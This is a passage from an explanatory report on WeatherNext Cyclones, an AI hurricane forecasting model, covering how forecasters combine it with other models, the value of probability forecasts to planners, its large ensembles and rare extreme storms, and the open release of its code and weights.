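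There is some evidence that it works. From 2023 to 2025, the official Atlantic track forecasts for days four and five were about as accurate as TVCA, a simple average of several models, but changed less from one cycle to the next. The drawback is that when a new forecast is correct, a forecaster who moves only a third of the way towards it keeps two-thirds of the old error.

The forecast released at 15:00 is the NHC's own, and the accompanying discussion carries the forecaster's name. The center can issue a special advisory before the next cycle if Marlow changes unexpectedly or a coast suddenly needs a warning.

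### Why forecasters average models, and what this one adds

TVCA is the Atlantic version of TVCN, the center's standard track consensus. IVCN is the equivalent for intensity. HCCA, the weighted consensus in the 2025 results, is also meant to correct each model's usual errors. A consensus normally includes only an ensemble's mean, so the 50 members of WeatherNext Cyclones don't outweigh the other models.

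Averaging works because models miss in different directions. If the errors have no overall bias, the typical (root-mean-square) error E of an average of N models is

E² = (1/N²) × Σ ρᵢⱼ σᵢ σⱼ

where σᵢ is the typical error of model i, ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between the errors of models i and j, and the sum covers every ordered pair, including each model with itself (for which ρ is 1). Suppose a consensus has four models, each with a typical error of 60 nautical miles and a correlation of 0.5 with the others. Here is what a fifth would do:

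| Fifth model | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|
| None | 47 nautical miles |
| Typical error 60, correlation 0.5 with the others | 46 |
| Typical error 45, correlation 0.5 with the others | 44 |
| Typical error 60, no correlation with the others | 40 |

In this example, a mediocre model is more useful than a better one because its mistakes differ from those of the other models. Wallace Hogsett of the NHC likewise told the National Weather Service that AI models and physics-based models complement each other because they make different kinds of errors. WeatherNext Cyclones can't be fully independent, though, because it starts from ECMWF's analyses and will inherit some of their errors.

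The developers tested adding their model to both of the center's averages. A referee wrote in the *Peer Review File* that this "greatly improves their skill" and treated it as one of the main reasons to publish. The referee also pointed out that, for intensity, IVCN with the model added beat IVCN alone up to five days ahead, not six as the draft claimed, and the developers changed the caption.

The review file contains no figure for either gain. Another referee asked what the developers had optimised in their weighted average, what data they had used, and whether the weights varied by ocean or lead time. The choice of data matters because weights fitted to the test storms would exaggerate the benefit. The developers replied that they had added the details to the paper. They also toned down a statement that a consensus "always" gives the best guidance.

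The intensity result is more surprising than the track result. When DeMaria and colleagues added four earlier AI models to the consensus for 2023, the track error fell by up to 11% at the longer lead times, but the intensity consensus didn't improve. Those models all predicted winds that were far too weak, and averaging can't remove an error that every new member shares. A model that improves the intensity consensus (IVCN) has at least overcome that problem.

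Forecasters still use a consensus, even though WeatherNext Cyclones alone had lower Atlantic track errors than HCCA over the first four days of the forecast in 2025. HCCA was better on intensity in the eastern Pacific that year, and it led on intensity again in early-season figures for 2026, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). A forecaster looking at Marlow doesn't know in advance which of the two will be more accurate.

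### Where people have used the model

There is good documentation of forecasters using WeatherNext Cyclones and very little of anyone else doing so.

The clearest case is the NHC, whose forecasters cited the model by name in their discussions. Cangialosi and colleagues describe 2025 as the first season in which the center used AI-based models in its live operations. Alet and colleagues report that forecasters at the UK Met Office also used the live forecasts. Two Met Office scientists, Caroline Bain and Helen Titley, co-authored the study. The supplement names no other agency and doesn't describe what the Met Office did with the forecasts, so it is hard to judge how much they mattered there.

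In *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*, Freedman reported that forecasters said the model let them reach the "holy grail" of predicting rapid changes in intensity. But for Melissa, the NHC's official intensity forecasts up to four days ahead had smaller errors than any of the guidance, so the forecasters were not simply copying one model.

Emergency managers, port authorities and aid agencies are known to have used the official forecast, which the model had influenced by an unknown amount. Jamaica's preparations for Melissa are an example. In the United States, the model's first season offered hardly any test of how planners would use the forecasts, because no hurricane made landfall there in 2025. Reinhart noted that this was the first such year in ten. Some planners may well have looked at the model's forecasts directly on Weather Lab, which is open to anyone, but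 the NHC's records would not show this.

### How long preparations take

A better forecast helps a planner if it arrives before the deadline for a decision. That deadline is earlier than the forecast arrival of the storm's centre suggests, because its strong winds arrive first. Marlow's centre is forecast to reach the island at noon on Thursday. If its 34-knot winds extend 100 nautical miles ahead of the centre, and the storm moves at about 10 knots, those winds will arrive ten hours earlier, around 02:00. Bus services and crane work should have stopped by then.

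The NHC usually issues a watch with 48 hours' notice and a warning with 36, so Marlow's watch would come around 02:00 on Tuesday and its warning around 14:00. Any job that takes longer than two days has to start before the watch is issued.

The next table shows an invented timetable for the island. Real timetables vary a great deal with roads, harbours and population. The table also lists the real average track errors, in nautical miles, for Atlantic forecasts at the same lead times in 2025.

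| Decision | Time needed (invented) | Official forecast | WeatherNext Cyclones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay out aid in advance; ship in food and medicine | 120 hours | 169 | 173 |
| Bring in power crews and their trucks by sea | 96 hours | 114 | 112 |
| Send ships out of port | 72 hours | 81 | 67 |
| Open shelters and evacuate the low-lying coast | 48 hours | 49 | 41 |
| Stop public transport | 24 hours | 31 | 26 |

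On these figures, the model would have helped the harbour master most. Its three-day error was 14 nautical miles smaller than the official forecast's, which could change whether a harbour master expects the eyewall or only a windy day. The aid agency would have gained nothing, because at five days the model was no better than the official forecast, but it would have gained in the eastern Pacific, where the model's five-day track forecasts were clearly better.

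Aid workers and power companies also have reason to want forecasts of storms that haven't formed yet. If a storm forms three days from land, a forecast made five days before landfall has to begin before the storm has a centre to track. The NHC has been moving toward earlier advisories. Reinhart reports that Hurricane Erick, which struck Mexico in June 2025, was the first storm for which the center issued advisories on a potential cyclone up to 72 hours before the effects on land. The study doesn't separately score the model's forecasts of storm formation, so the model's value is least certain for these earliest decisions.

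Official forecasts tend to be better when a US coast is under a watch or warning. Cangialosi and colleagues found this for track at every lead time from 2021 to 2025, and for intensity at lead times of three days or more. They attribute the improvement mainly to extra observations, such as those from aircraft. During Hurricane Imelda in September 2025, the models split into two groups, and early official forecasts took the storm closer to the south-eastern United States than it actually went. The NHC sent a jet around both Imelda and nearby Humberto on the same flights. An AI model that starts from an analysis depends on these measurements as much as any other model does.

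### From a storm's path to the odds for one town

Unlike a line on a map, an ensemble can show how likely a town is to get hurricane-force winds, if each member has wind radii as well as a track. For each member, a program marks every place that the 64-knot winds cover. If those winds cover the island's port in 9 of Marlow's 50 members, the probability of hurricane-force winds there is 18%.

The model forecasts in six-hour steps, so the developers interpolate between them to account for the storm's movement. A hurricane travelling at 12 knots covers 72 nautical miles in six hours. If its 64-knot winds reach 25 miles from the centre, two successive snapshots without interpolation would make 22 miles of coast between them appear untouched by those winds.

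Planners also need to know whether a probability refers to one moment or to the whole forecast. Suppose 10 of 50 members predict that the wind will reach a town on Wednesday night, 15 others predict Thursday morning and another 10 predict Thursday evening. The chance of the wind at any one of those times is at most 30%, but the chance that it comes at some point is 70%. Someone deciding whether to board up a hospital needs the second number, which meteorologists call the cumulative probability.

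Alet and colleagues checked both kinds for 2023 and 2024, at 3, 5, 7 and 10 days ahead and for winds of at least 34, 50 and 64 knots. They found the model's wind probabilities more reliable than those of ENS. One likely reason is that ENS represents a storm's core in less detail and so tends to make the winds too weak, which would make its areas of hurricane-force wind too small.

A useful forecast has to be reliable, but it also has to give higher probabilities before days with hurricane-force winds than before other days. If a coast gets such winds on 1% of days in September, a forecaster who says "1%" every day that month is perfectly reliable but no help to anyone deciding when to prepare.

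### When a 10% chance is enough

Decision theorists use a simple model of this choice, the cost-loss rule. Protecting the port costs C. If the hurricane comes and the port is unprotected, it loses an extra L. With a probability p of the hurricane, the expected loss from doing nothing is p × L, so protection pays when

p × L > C, or p > C / L

If protecting a port costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100, the port should act whenever the probability of that loss is above 10%, so at 18% the harbour master sends the ships out. If evacuating a hospital costs 40 and prevents a loss of 100, its threshold is 40%, so it should stay put on the same forecast.

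People find the low thresholds hard to accept. A port that acts whenever the probability is just over 10% will prepare needlessly about nine times out of ten, but this is still the cheapest policy over many storms.

Relative economic value measures how much a forecast saves someone who uses it this way. Suppose the port faces 100 threats and a hurricane arrives in five of them. As before, protection costs 10 and an unprotected hit costs 100. Following the forecast, the port protects itself 12 times, including before four of the five hurricanes.

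| Policy | Cost of protection | Losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never protect | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Always protect | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Follow the forecast | 120 | 100 | 220 |
| Know the future | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Without a forecast, the port's best choice is never to protect, at a cost of 500. Perfect knowledge would save 450 of that and the forecast saves 280, so its relative economic value is

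(500 − 220) / (500 − 50) = 0.62

A value of 1 would mean the forecast is perfect, and 0 would mean it is no better than knowing how often hurricanes come. The value depends on the user. A port with protection costs of 50 might use the same ensemble and prepare four times, with a hurricane coming three of those times. It would spend 200 on protection and lose 200 to hurricanes it hadn't prepared for, a total of 400. The total would be 500 with no forecast and 250 with a perfect one, so the forecast's value to the port would be only 0.4.

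Alet and colleagues calculated this for cost-loss ratios from 0.001 to 1, at lead times from 3 to 10 days. WeatherNext Cyclones had significantly higher value than ENS for cumulative probabilities of both track and wind. It also beat GenCast on track, but they couldn't be compared on wind because GenCast doesn't predict wind radii. Alet and colleagues describe the gain over ENS as substantial at "many lead times", and present it as curves rather than one overall figure.

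Unlike the comparisons of average error, this test penalises misses and false alarms. But two features make its values hard to apply to a real port.

For each ensemble, the developers tried every probability threshold and kept the one that gave the highest value. If a model's probabilities were twice as high as they should be, for example, a port with a ratio of 10% would be scored as if it knew to wait for a forecast of 20%. This probably helped ENS more, because its probabilities were less reliable, so the new model's lead doesn't come just from better calibration. A real planner can't pick the best threshold afterwards and would get somewhat less value from either ensemble.

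The test also compares WeatherNext Cyclones with raw ENS probabilities rather than with the official forecast, which already draws on many models. A harbour master who doesn't use WeatherNext Cyclones would rely on the official forecast. And the test scores decisions at points on a grid, many of them in open ocean where there are no ports to protect.

The cost-loss rule doesn't cover whether to wait, a decision that takes up much of planners' time. Under the rule, the hospital stays put on Monday, when the probability is 18%. By Tuesday the probability may be 5% or 60%. If evacuation takes only a day, the hospital can wait for the better forecast and still have time to leave. If it takes two and a half days, the hospital has to decide on Monday. An accurate forecast three days ahead is therefore most useful to those whose preparations take the longest.

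### Relying on the model

The NHC uses a blend of the best models rather than WeatherNext Cyclones alone because every storm poses different problems, Brennan said in the interview with Meszaros. WeatherNext Cyclones had the best track forecasts for Hurricane Isaias in October 2026, for example, but its intensity forecasts were worse than the blend's.

A blend of forecasts protects against error less than it seems to if those forecasts share a weakness. WeatherNext Cyclones, ENS and ECMWF's single forecast all start from ECMWF's estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. If that estimate is wrong about the core of a small storm, all three may agree and still be wrong.

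Forecasters are also uneasy about following a model whose forecasts they can't explain. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist who has advised the NHC, told Meszaros that forecasters don't know why such models get a forecast right or wrong. "It makes us a little uncomfortable," said Brian McNoldy, who had praised the model's 2025 results. James Franklin, who co-wrote the study, presented the same property as a strength, telling Michigan Public that AI models find patterns too subtle for a person to extract.

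Hogsett said researchers are working on explanations and will probably have a more complete answer in a few years. Until then, forecasters can rely on the model's record, which is a good reason to trust it for an ordinary storm but a weaker one for a storm unlike any in the record. For track, a forecaster can check whether the area of high pressure steering Marlow looks plausible on the model's weather maps. There is less to check for wind speed, because it comes from a separate output that the maps don't explain.

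The public can also see the forecasts before forecasters have assessed them. Weather Lab shows individual ensemble members, and one alarming track through a city represents a 2% chance. Someone who followed only the model's mean during Melissa would have seen the predicted track head for Hispaniola, then cross Jamaica, then jump south-west, all within about a day and a half. Hogsett advised following the official forecast instead. One reason, which Brennan gave, is that forecasters work out what hazards the storm will bring. A track and a wind speed give little information about storm surge or flooding.

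Finally, the NHC doesn't control the model. Cangialosi and colleagues noted that some AI systems did not always deliver forecasts on time in 2025. A public agency can cope with a missing run as long as it keeps its other models running.

Frequent updates are another difficulty. Lowry pointed out that developers can improve an AI model within months or even weeks, while physics-based models change once a year at most. Faster updates are good for accuracy, but forecasters learn when to distrust a model by watching it through many storms, and each new version makes some of that experience out of date. The NHC's staff reduce the problem by working closely with the developers and giving them regular feedback.

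Google's model in turn depends on ECMWF's analyses, which it needs every six hours, and on the storm records that public agencies compile. In the *Peer Review File*, one of the study's referees worried that the paper made cyclone forecasting look like a solved problem at a time when governments were cutting funds for public weather services. The developers added limitations to their conclusion and softened the language. When the referee pressed them about research that doesn't use AI, they answered that they couldn't justify categorical statements in the paper about the future of such research.

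## A thousand forecasts per storm and the rarest hurricanes

In 2025 WeatherNext Cyclones made 50 forecasts of each storm at a time, and its developers raised the number to 1,000 for the 2026 season. Lapointe presented the larger ensemble as an answer to "gray swans", extremes so rare that the training data contain few or no similar cases. A thousand forecasts estimate small probabilities much better than 50, but that may not be what predicting gray swans requires, because a storm that is rare in the historical record may be likely given the weather conditions at the time.

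### What 950 more members add

The program starts with the usual 64 members. According to Alet and colleagues, 256 of Google's TPU chips then make another 240 with each of the four copies of the network, and the program keeps 1,000 of the resulting 1,024. At about a minute per forecast, the extra members should need about four minutes of calculation. The whole job takes about 20 minutes, including writing the results to disk. The extra time may be due to the amount of data, since a thousand forecasts contain about 5 trillion numbers.

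If an outcome has probability p in each member, and the members are independent, the chance that none of N members contains it is

(1 − p)^N

| Probability of the outcome | Missing from all 50 members | Missing from all 1,000 members |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% of the time | Practically never |
| 1% | 61% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 90% |

If Marlow, the invented storm, has a 1% chance of turning towards a city, a forecaster with 50 ensemble members would see no sign of the turn about 60% of the time. In most of the other cases exactly one member would turn, implying a 2% chance, twice the right figure. With 1,000 members, about ten would turn, give or take three.

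A larger ensemble also helps answer follow-up questions. If Marlow goes north in 10% of members, an ensemble of 50 has only five such forecasts, too few to estimate how strong the storm would be on that path. An ensemble of 1,000 has about 100.

If the ensemble is well calibrated, increasing it from 50 members to 1,000 reduces the typical error of its mean, the single best guess, by less than 1%. An 11-knot error would shrink by about 0.1 knot.

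The members are not fully independent, because they all come from the same four networks and start from the same analysis. If Monday's analysis underestimates the strength of the high-pressure area north of Marlow, every member starts with that mistake.

### The rise from 0.5 to 0.7

In the published reviews, a referee who asked the developers to clarify a sentence in their manuscript mentioned a quantity that "jumps from 0.5" with 50 members to 0.7 with 1,000. The referee didn't name the quantity, but it appears to have been relative economic value, because Alet and colleagues replaced the sentence with a comparison of that measure.

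On that reading, the larger ensemble gave users 70% of the savings that perfect knowledge would bring, instead of 50%. The 70% is not the share of rare storms it predicted. The exchange doesn't include a lead time or wind speed for either number, and the developers dropped both numbers, so they are weak evidence.

For users with a cost-loss ratio of 0.001, a 1,000-member ensemble had more value seven days ahead than a 50-member ensemble had five days ahead. Gaining two days by enlarging the ensemble alone is striking, but this was the lowest ratio the developers tested, where a larger ensemble should help most.

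A ratio of 0.001 describes someone with a very cheap precaution, such as a firm that can spend $1,000 on moving equipment indoors to avoid losing $1 million. The firm should act whenever the chance of the loss is above 0.1%. An ensemble of 50 can't express a probability between zero and 2%, so the firm's best policy may be to act if any member at all brings hurricane-force winds to its site. Suppose the real chance is 0.5%:

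| Ensemble | Chance that no member hits the site | Average cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| 50 members | 78% | About $4,100 |
| 1,000 members | 0.7% | About $1,030 |

The port with a cost-loss ratio of 10% would gain much less. A 50-member ensemble usually estimates a 10% chance to within about 4 percentage points, and when the real probability is close to the port's 10% threshold, acting and waiting cost nearly the same. The supplement plots the value of both ensemble sizes across all cost-loss ratios but gives no figures for the difference.

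A 0.5% chance of hurricane-force winds at one site usually means that an ordinary hurricane will probably go somewhere else, not that the storm would be a gray swan.

### Storms beyond the training data

Lin and Emanuel first used "gray swan" in climate science, according to *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*. They meant an extreme that is physically possible but so rare that it is missing from the historical record. One of their examples, quoted in *Assessing Catastrophes—Dragon‐Kings, Black, and Gray Swans—for Science‐Policy*, is a storm surge with a one in 1,000 chance of being exceeded in a given year. The 46 years from 1979 to 2024 would have had about a 5% chance of including such a surge at any one place.

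The most direct experiment on cyclones is *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues. They trained several versions of FourCastNet, NVIDIA's early AI weather model, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. They trained one version on all the data and another with Category 3 to 5 cyclones removed worldwide. They then tested the models on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

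The version trained without strong cyclones could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms. Its training data included plenty of weaker storms, but it did not learn from them how much stronger a storm could get. A general score would not have revealed this failure, because the versions forecast ordinary global weather about equally well.

The researchers also trained versions of the model on data that left out strong cyclones from only one region, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. These versions kept some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms in that region, presumably because they had learned from storms elsewhere.

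A 2024 storm in Dubai gave a similar result. Its rainfall was about twice the highest in the training data for that region, yet GraphCast forecast it eight days ahead. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* attributes this to similar storms elsewhere. The researchers found no evidence that the model had extrapolated from weaker storms.

These findings suggest that WeatherNext Cyclones, which learned from storms in every ocean, may cope with the first Category 5 on a coast that has never had one. A storm stronger than any on record would be harder to forecast. But FourCastNet is a poor guide to how WeatherNext Cyclones would perform, because it made single forecasts and had no storm records to learn from. Sun and colleagues also withheld far more intense storms from it than are missing from the training data for WeatherNext Cyclones, which include many Category 5 storms.

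### The argument over record-breaking weather

Studies of other extremes disagree, largely over how to score forecasts. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* compared single forecasts from GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with ECMWF's main physics-based forecast. The AI models did worse on record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and their errors tended to be larger when a record was broken by a wider margin.

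That is a serious result, but part of it may come from comparing different kinds of forecast. An AI model trained on squared error tends to forecast a value between the possible outcomes, whether for temperature or a storm's wind. If tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 40°C or 46°C, and the record is 45°C, the model will forecast 43°C and never predict a record, whereas a physics-based run will predict a record half the time.

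A test that looks only at days when a record fell also fails to penalise a model for predicting records that never came. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) examines how such choices affect the rankings. It contrasts the record-breaking results with an earlier study in which AI models did slightly better on the most extreme 5% of heat and wind events.

One way around the problem is to correct a model's systematic errors before scoring how informative its forecasts are. If a model always forecasts 43 degrees before a 46-degree day and 38 before a 40-degree day, its forecasts are wrong, but a user can still work out the actual temperature from them. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) used a score of this kind and found that GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most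 settings. The ranking stayed largely the same at record-breaking thresholds. However, the correction has to be learned from past cases, which don't exist for a true gray swan.

The other way is to compare ensembles with ensembles. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) did this for heat over land. The AI ensembles beat ECMWF's in every region and at every lead time, even after the researchers statistically corrected ECMWF's forecasts. The AI ensembles also missed fewer records and gave better-calibrated probabilities for the extremes.

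This study is the most relevant of these to WeatherNext Cyclones, which is also an ensemble, and it is evidence against the idea that AI models are bound to fail at extremes. But a record temperature may beat the old one by just a degree or two and often comes from a familiar weather pattern, so the finding may not extend to the winds in a hurricane's core.

### Why more members can't correct a bad tail

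Generating more forecasts for a storm shows the model's range of possible outcomes in more detail, but it doesn't correct that range if the model has learned it wrongly.

Suppose there is really a 2% chance that Marlow's winds will exceed 150 knots, but the model has learned to produce such winds in only 0.5% of its members. If q is the model's probability and p the real one, the expected squared error of an estimate from N members is

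(q − p)² + q(1 − q)/N

| Members | Error from sampling | Error from the model | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 percentage points | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000 | Under 0.01 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Only the sampling error shrinks. If the model never produces winds above 150 knots at all, no ensemble of any size will contain them.

Some evidence suggests that training data affect forecasts in this way. Chalumeau and colleagues found that storm winds and pressures in the weather-only version of the model were distributed more like those in ERA5, the dataset used for most of its training, than like those in the finer analyses used in the last stage. They also found errors in the ensemble's calibration. Neither finding applies directly to WeatherNext Cyclones' separate wind forecasts, which are based on real storm records. The weather-only version's lead over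 ENS was also larger around cyclones than over the globe as a whole, the opposite of what a general weakness at extremes would produce.

The published tests of WeatherNext Cyclones can't show whether its smallest probabilities are accurate. The reliability charts put 0.1% and 9% forecasts in the same band. Relative economic value depends on small probabilities, but the developers picked the best thresholds afterwards, so a model that gave 0.5% whenever the real chance was 2% would score little or no worse.

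Better charts wouldn't entirely solve this. If a model correctly gives each of 100 unrelated storms a 1% chance of reaching some extreme, there is a 37% chance that none of them will. If the real chance is 3% per storm, there is still a 5% chance that none will. It could therefore take many seasons to tell whether the real chance is 1% or 3%.

A more practical test is to remove the strongest storms from the training data and retrain the model. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes such a test of StormGen, an AI model that generates rainstorms over south-east Texas. Before training, its developers removed all 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey's. They then had the model generate 32 versions of each removed window from its opening rainfall. Nobody appears to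 have published an equivalent test for WeatherNext Cyclones, which would mean retraining it without, say, every storm above 140 knots. One copy of the network takes about four days to train, so the experiment is feasible for Google.

Researchers can also search for extremes instead of waiting for a random draw to produce one. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a weather model that let them calculate how each small change in the starting state would alter the later forecast. They began with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, and found that small changes were enough to make it turn west into the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy had in 2012. The altered storm's central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. The method found similar outcomes for four other Atlantic hurricanes.

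WeatherNext Cyclones doesn't vary the starting state, so it can reach outcomes like these only through its random numbers, and it may reach some of them too seldom. A search, however, doesn't show how likely its result is, and Lin and Emanuel considered a gray swan prediction "meaningful and practically useful only when associated with some likelihood". An ensemble gives a likelihood, which is accurate only if the ensemble produces extreme outcomes at the right rate.

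### Melissa and rapid intensification

Google DeepMind gives rapid intensification "as occurred during Hurricane Melissa" as an example of the rare scenarios that 1,000 members capture. Melissa is an odd choice, because an ensemble of 50 had already captured it, with about 40 members reaching Category 5 three days before landfall. An estimate of 80% is uncertain by about 6 percentage points with 50 members and about 1 point with 1,000. That difference seems very unlikely to change what a forecaster or a Jamaican official would do.

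Melissa was also not strictly a gray swan, because the model's training period included storms at least as strong. Melissa's winds peaked at 165 knots, the same as Hurricane Allen's in 1980, and Hurricane Patricia reached 185 knots off Mexico in 2015. Melissa is good evidence that the model can forecast a storm near the top of the range it learned from, days ahead, while the storm is still weak, but it provides no evidence about storms above that range.

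Much the same applies to rapid intensification. It is uncommon in any one forecast, but the Atlantic had 23 episodes in 2025 alone, so the training data contain many examples. The model's good results on it in the 2023 and 2024 tests were therefore for a type of event that is hard to time but has many precedents. Even Otis, whose winds rose by 90 knots in a day, had a precedent in Patricia, whose winds had risen by 105.

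The larger ensemble could matter most for a storm like Otis. Suppose that on the morning before landfall, a model had given Otis a 1% chance of strengthening as much as it did. An ensemble of 50 forecasts would probably have contained none that showed this, while an ensemble of 1,000 would have contained about ten. Forecasters would still have had to decide what to tell Acapulco based on those ten.

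## The release of the code and weights, August 2026

On 6 August 2026, the day the *Nature* study came out, Google DeepMind released the code and weights of WeatherNext Cyclones. The weights are the numbers a network learns in training, so anyone who has them can run the model without training it again. Two of Gizmodo's reasons for the award depend on this release. Its claim that the code is open to everyone is largely correct. Its claim that communities without the means for traditional forecasting can use the model is harder to judge, because a weather office needs dozens of forecasts every six hours, and each one starts from data that few institutions can produce.

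### Three models with overlapping names

The release contains three new models. WeatherNext Cyclones ran live in the 2025 season. WeatherNext 2 is a later update that Google put into service that October. It has the same design and also forecasts cyclones, but it adds wind at 100 metres, according to kashif in *WeatherNext 2*. The third is a small model for people with limited computing power.

| Model | Grid spacing | Networks per version | Other names |
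|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext Cyclones | 28 km | 4 | WN-C in the study |
| WeatherNext 2 | 28 km | 4 | None |
| Small version | 111 km | 1 | WeatherNext 2-mini in Google DeepMind's announcement; WN-C Mini in the study |

The study's name for the small version fits better. Its files are called "WeatherNextCyclones_Mini", as kashif notes in *WeatherNext 2 Mini*, and its listed outputs do not include the 100-metre wind. Google's *Our WeatherNext 2 AI model demonstrated a massive leap forward* (2026), a short post from the same day, calls the whole release WeatherNext 2. Reproducing the *Nature* results requires the files labelled Cyclones.

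According to kashif, those files come in three versions, two used in the study's tests on 2023 and 2024 and one that ran live in 2025. This is more useful than releasing only the newest model, because outsiders can repeat the tests on storms that were not in the networks' training data.

### The licences

Google licenses the code under Apache 2.0 and the other materials under Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 (CC BY). kashif lists the weights under CC BY. Both licences allow commercial use and modified versions, as long as users keep the required notices and credit the source. An insurer could build a paid hurricane service on the weights, for example. Google supplies everything without a warranty.

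These terms are looser than GraphCast's. The licence for GraphCast's weights prohibited commercial use, according to *DeepMind GraphCast*, a copy of the weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

The open licence is also looser than the terms for the models that Google runs for customers on its cloud service. Google forbids those customers to use the models or their forecasts to develop a competing product. CC BY applies to Google's forecast data only once the time being forecast is at least an hour in the past, too late for the forecast to serve as a warning. The insurer would have to run the downloaded weights itself to get the full freedom of the open licence.

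Google now shows forecasts from WeatherNext 3, the successor model, on Weather Lab, but did not include it in its list of open models in late November 2026. On the page with that list, Google describes the repository as containing model code, weights and demonstration notebooks. It doesn't mention training code, which the developers had promised in a minimal form.

### What the referees asked for

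That promise resulted from the study's peer review. According to the *Peer Review File*, the developers had first submitted only parts of the code, and the *Nature* editor and most of the referees raised this. One referee found the code too "high-level" to explain the network's architecture or training. Another said nobody could run it without knowing the required software and hardware, and asked for a model small enough to try. A third worried that the code would stay "confined within the NHC/DeepMind communities", holding back forecasting centres in other regions. Only one thought the submission sufficient, because a programmer could combine it with the public GraphCast code.

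In response, the developers gave the referees the complete tracker and the code that turns storm records into maps. They committed to releasing the weights, the full code for running the model and a minimal training pipeline once the journal accepted the paper. They said they were waiting because live use had already shown that the model worked, they were still rewriting the network code, and their training system was too large and too dependent on Google's chips for a referee to replicate.

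In the second round, a referee ran the demonstration notebook "without any hurdles" but noted that the architecture and weights were still missing. The referees therefore seem to have approved the study without running the complete model. They had other evidence, since the live forecasts were public and the developers offered access to a hosted version that returned weather maps for any starting data. But an outsider could not check the cyclone forecasts from start to finish until August.

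### What it costs to run

Google DeepMind says one 15-day forecast takes less than a minute on one of Google's TPU chips. Alet and colleagues specify a TPU v5p, a data-centre chip. In one reply to a referee, the developers said the forecast takes about two minutes. The live system uses 64 such chips for the regular ensemble and 256 for the large one.

Each of the 64 chips makes one ensemble member in about a minute, so the whole ensemble takes about 64 chip-minutes, or about an hour on a single chip. The next table gives times for other hardware. The last four rows are calculated from the published times for single forecasts or steps, and leave out the time for loading data and saving results.

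| Forecast | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One member, 15 days | 1 TPU v5p | Just under 1 minute |
| 1,000 members | 256 TPUs | About 20 minutes, including saving |
| 50 members | 1 TPU v5p | About 50 minutes |
| 1,000 members | 1 TPU v5p | About 17 hours |
| One member, 15 days | kashif's ordinary processor | About 1 hour 36 minutes |
| 50 members of the small version | 1 TPU v4, an older chip | 17 to 21 minutes |

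A run is too late for the NHC after six and a half hours, and ECMWF needs the first three to collect observations. That leaves at most three and a half hours for ECMWF to finish the analysis and for the office to download it and run the model. One chip could run 50 members in that time, but not 1,000. On kashif's processor, 50 members would take more than three days.

Memory is another obstacle. kashif found that one member of the full model needs roughly 50 gigabytes, more than ordinary consumer graphics cards have, so an office would have to buy or rent data-centre hardware. Renting may not be expensive, since four regular ensembles a day take little more than four chip-hours. Four large ensembles a day would need about three chips running around the clock.

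A physics-based forecast clearly takes far more computing, but it is hard to say how much more. In a slide presentation, Google DeepMind gave 6–7 hours of computing for one forecast with ECMWF's 9 km model, but not the number of processors. According to the same slides, the physics-based model has 200 million grid points and moves forward 7.5 minutes at a time, so a 15-day forecast takes 2,880 steps. WeatherNext Cyclones takes 60 steps on a grid of about 13.5 million points, counting all 13 levels. The physics-based model therefore makes about 700 times as many grid-point updates. The difference in total computing may be smaller, because a neural network may do much more arithmetic for each point, but a very large saving is plausible.

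WeatherNext Cyclones covers every storm on the globe in one run, whereas HAFS would need 300,000 processor cores to make 50 forecasts of a single storm.

### What it cost to train

The developers told the referees that each of the four networks took about four days and 560 chip-days of computing to train, which implies about 140 chips running at once. Training all four took 2,240 chip-days, or just over six years on a single chip. That much computing would produce the regular ensemble four times a day for about 34 years.

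Very few weather agencies have the resources to repeat this, and with the published weights they don't need to. An agency that wanted to adapt the model to its own region could start from the weights and train the model only a little further. It would need training code and people who know how to use it.

### How much accuracy the small version loses

The small version is the easiest to try without special hardware. It runs on a single TPU in a free notebook on Colab, Google's service for running code in a web browser. kashif reports that it has 56.7 million parameters, less than a third as many as one full-size network, and that it can run on an NVIDIA P100, a graphics processor from 2016.

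The small version still mostly beats the older models, but Alet and colleagues plot its loss of accuracy without stating it in knots or kilometres. The few numbers from kashif's tests of the converted models are all for one six-hour forecast from 7 October 2024, and they measure general weather rather than cyclones.

| Typical error after six hours | Full model | Small version | Assuming no change |
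|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature about 5.5 km up | 0.32°C | 0.41°C | 1.2°C |
| Height of the 500-hectopascal pressure level | 2.6 m | 3.2 m | 23 m |
| Air temperature near the ground | 0.80°C | 0.79°C | 2.6°C |

Compared with the full version, the small version's errors were about a quarter larger higher in the atmosphere and no larger near the ground. kashif scored each model on its own grid, which favored the small version because a coarser grid has less detail to get wrong. The full version had the advantage of training on data through 2024, including the day it was forecasting, while the small one had trained only through 2023. kashif meant the test to show that the conversion worked, and it is not good evidence of how much the two versions differ in accuracy.

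The small version's probabilities are a more serious weakness for a forecaster. Alet and colleagues found that its ensemble members differ too much in the first days of a forecast, which makes its probabilities of rapid intensification less reliable. They attribute this to the coarser starting data. An island's weather office might care about those probabilities more than any other output, since a storm that strengthens a day before landfall leaves little time to react. The developers describe the small version as a "lightweight demonstration" that does not reflect the full model's skill.

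### Who has run the released model

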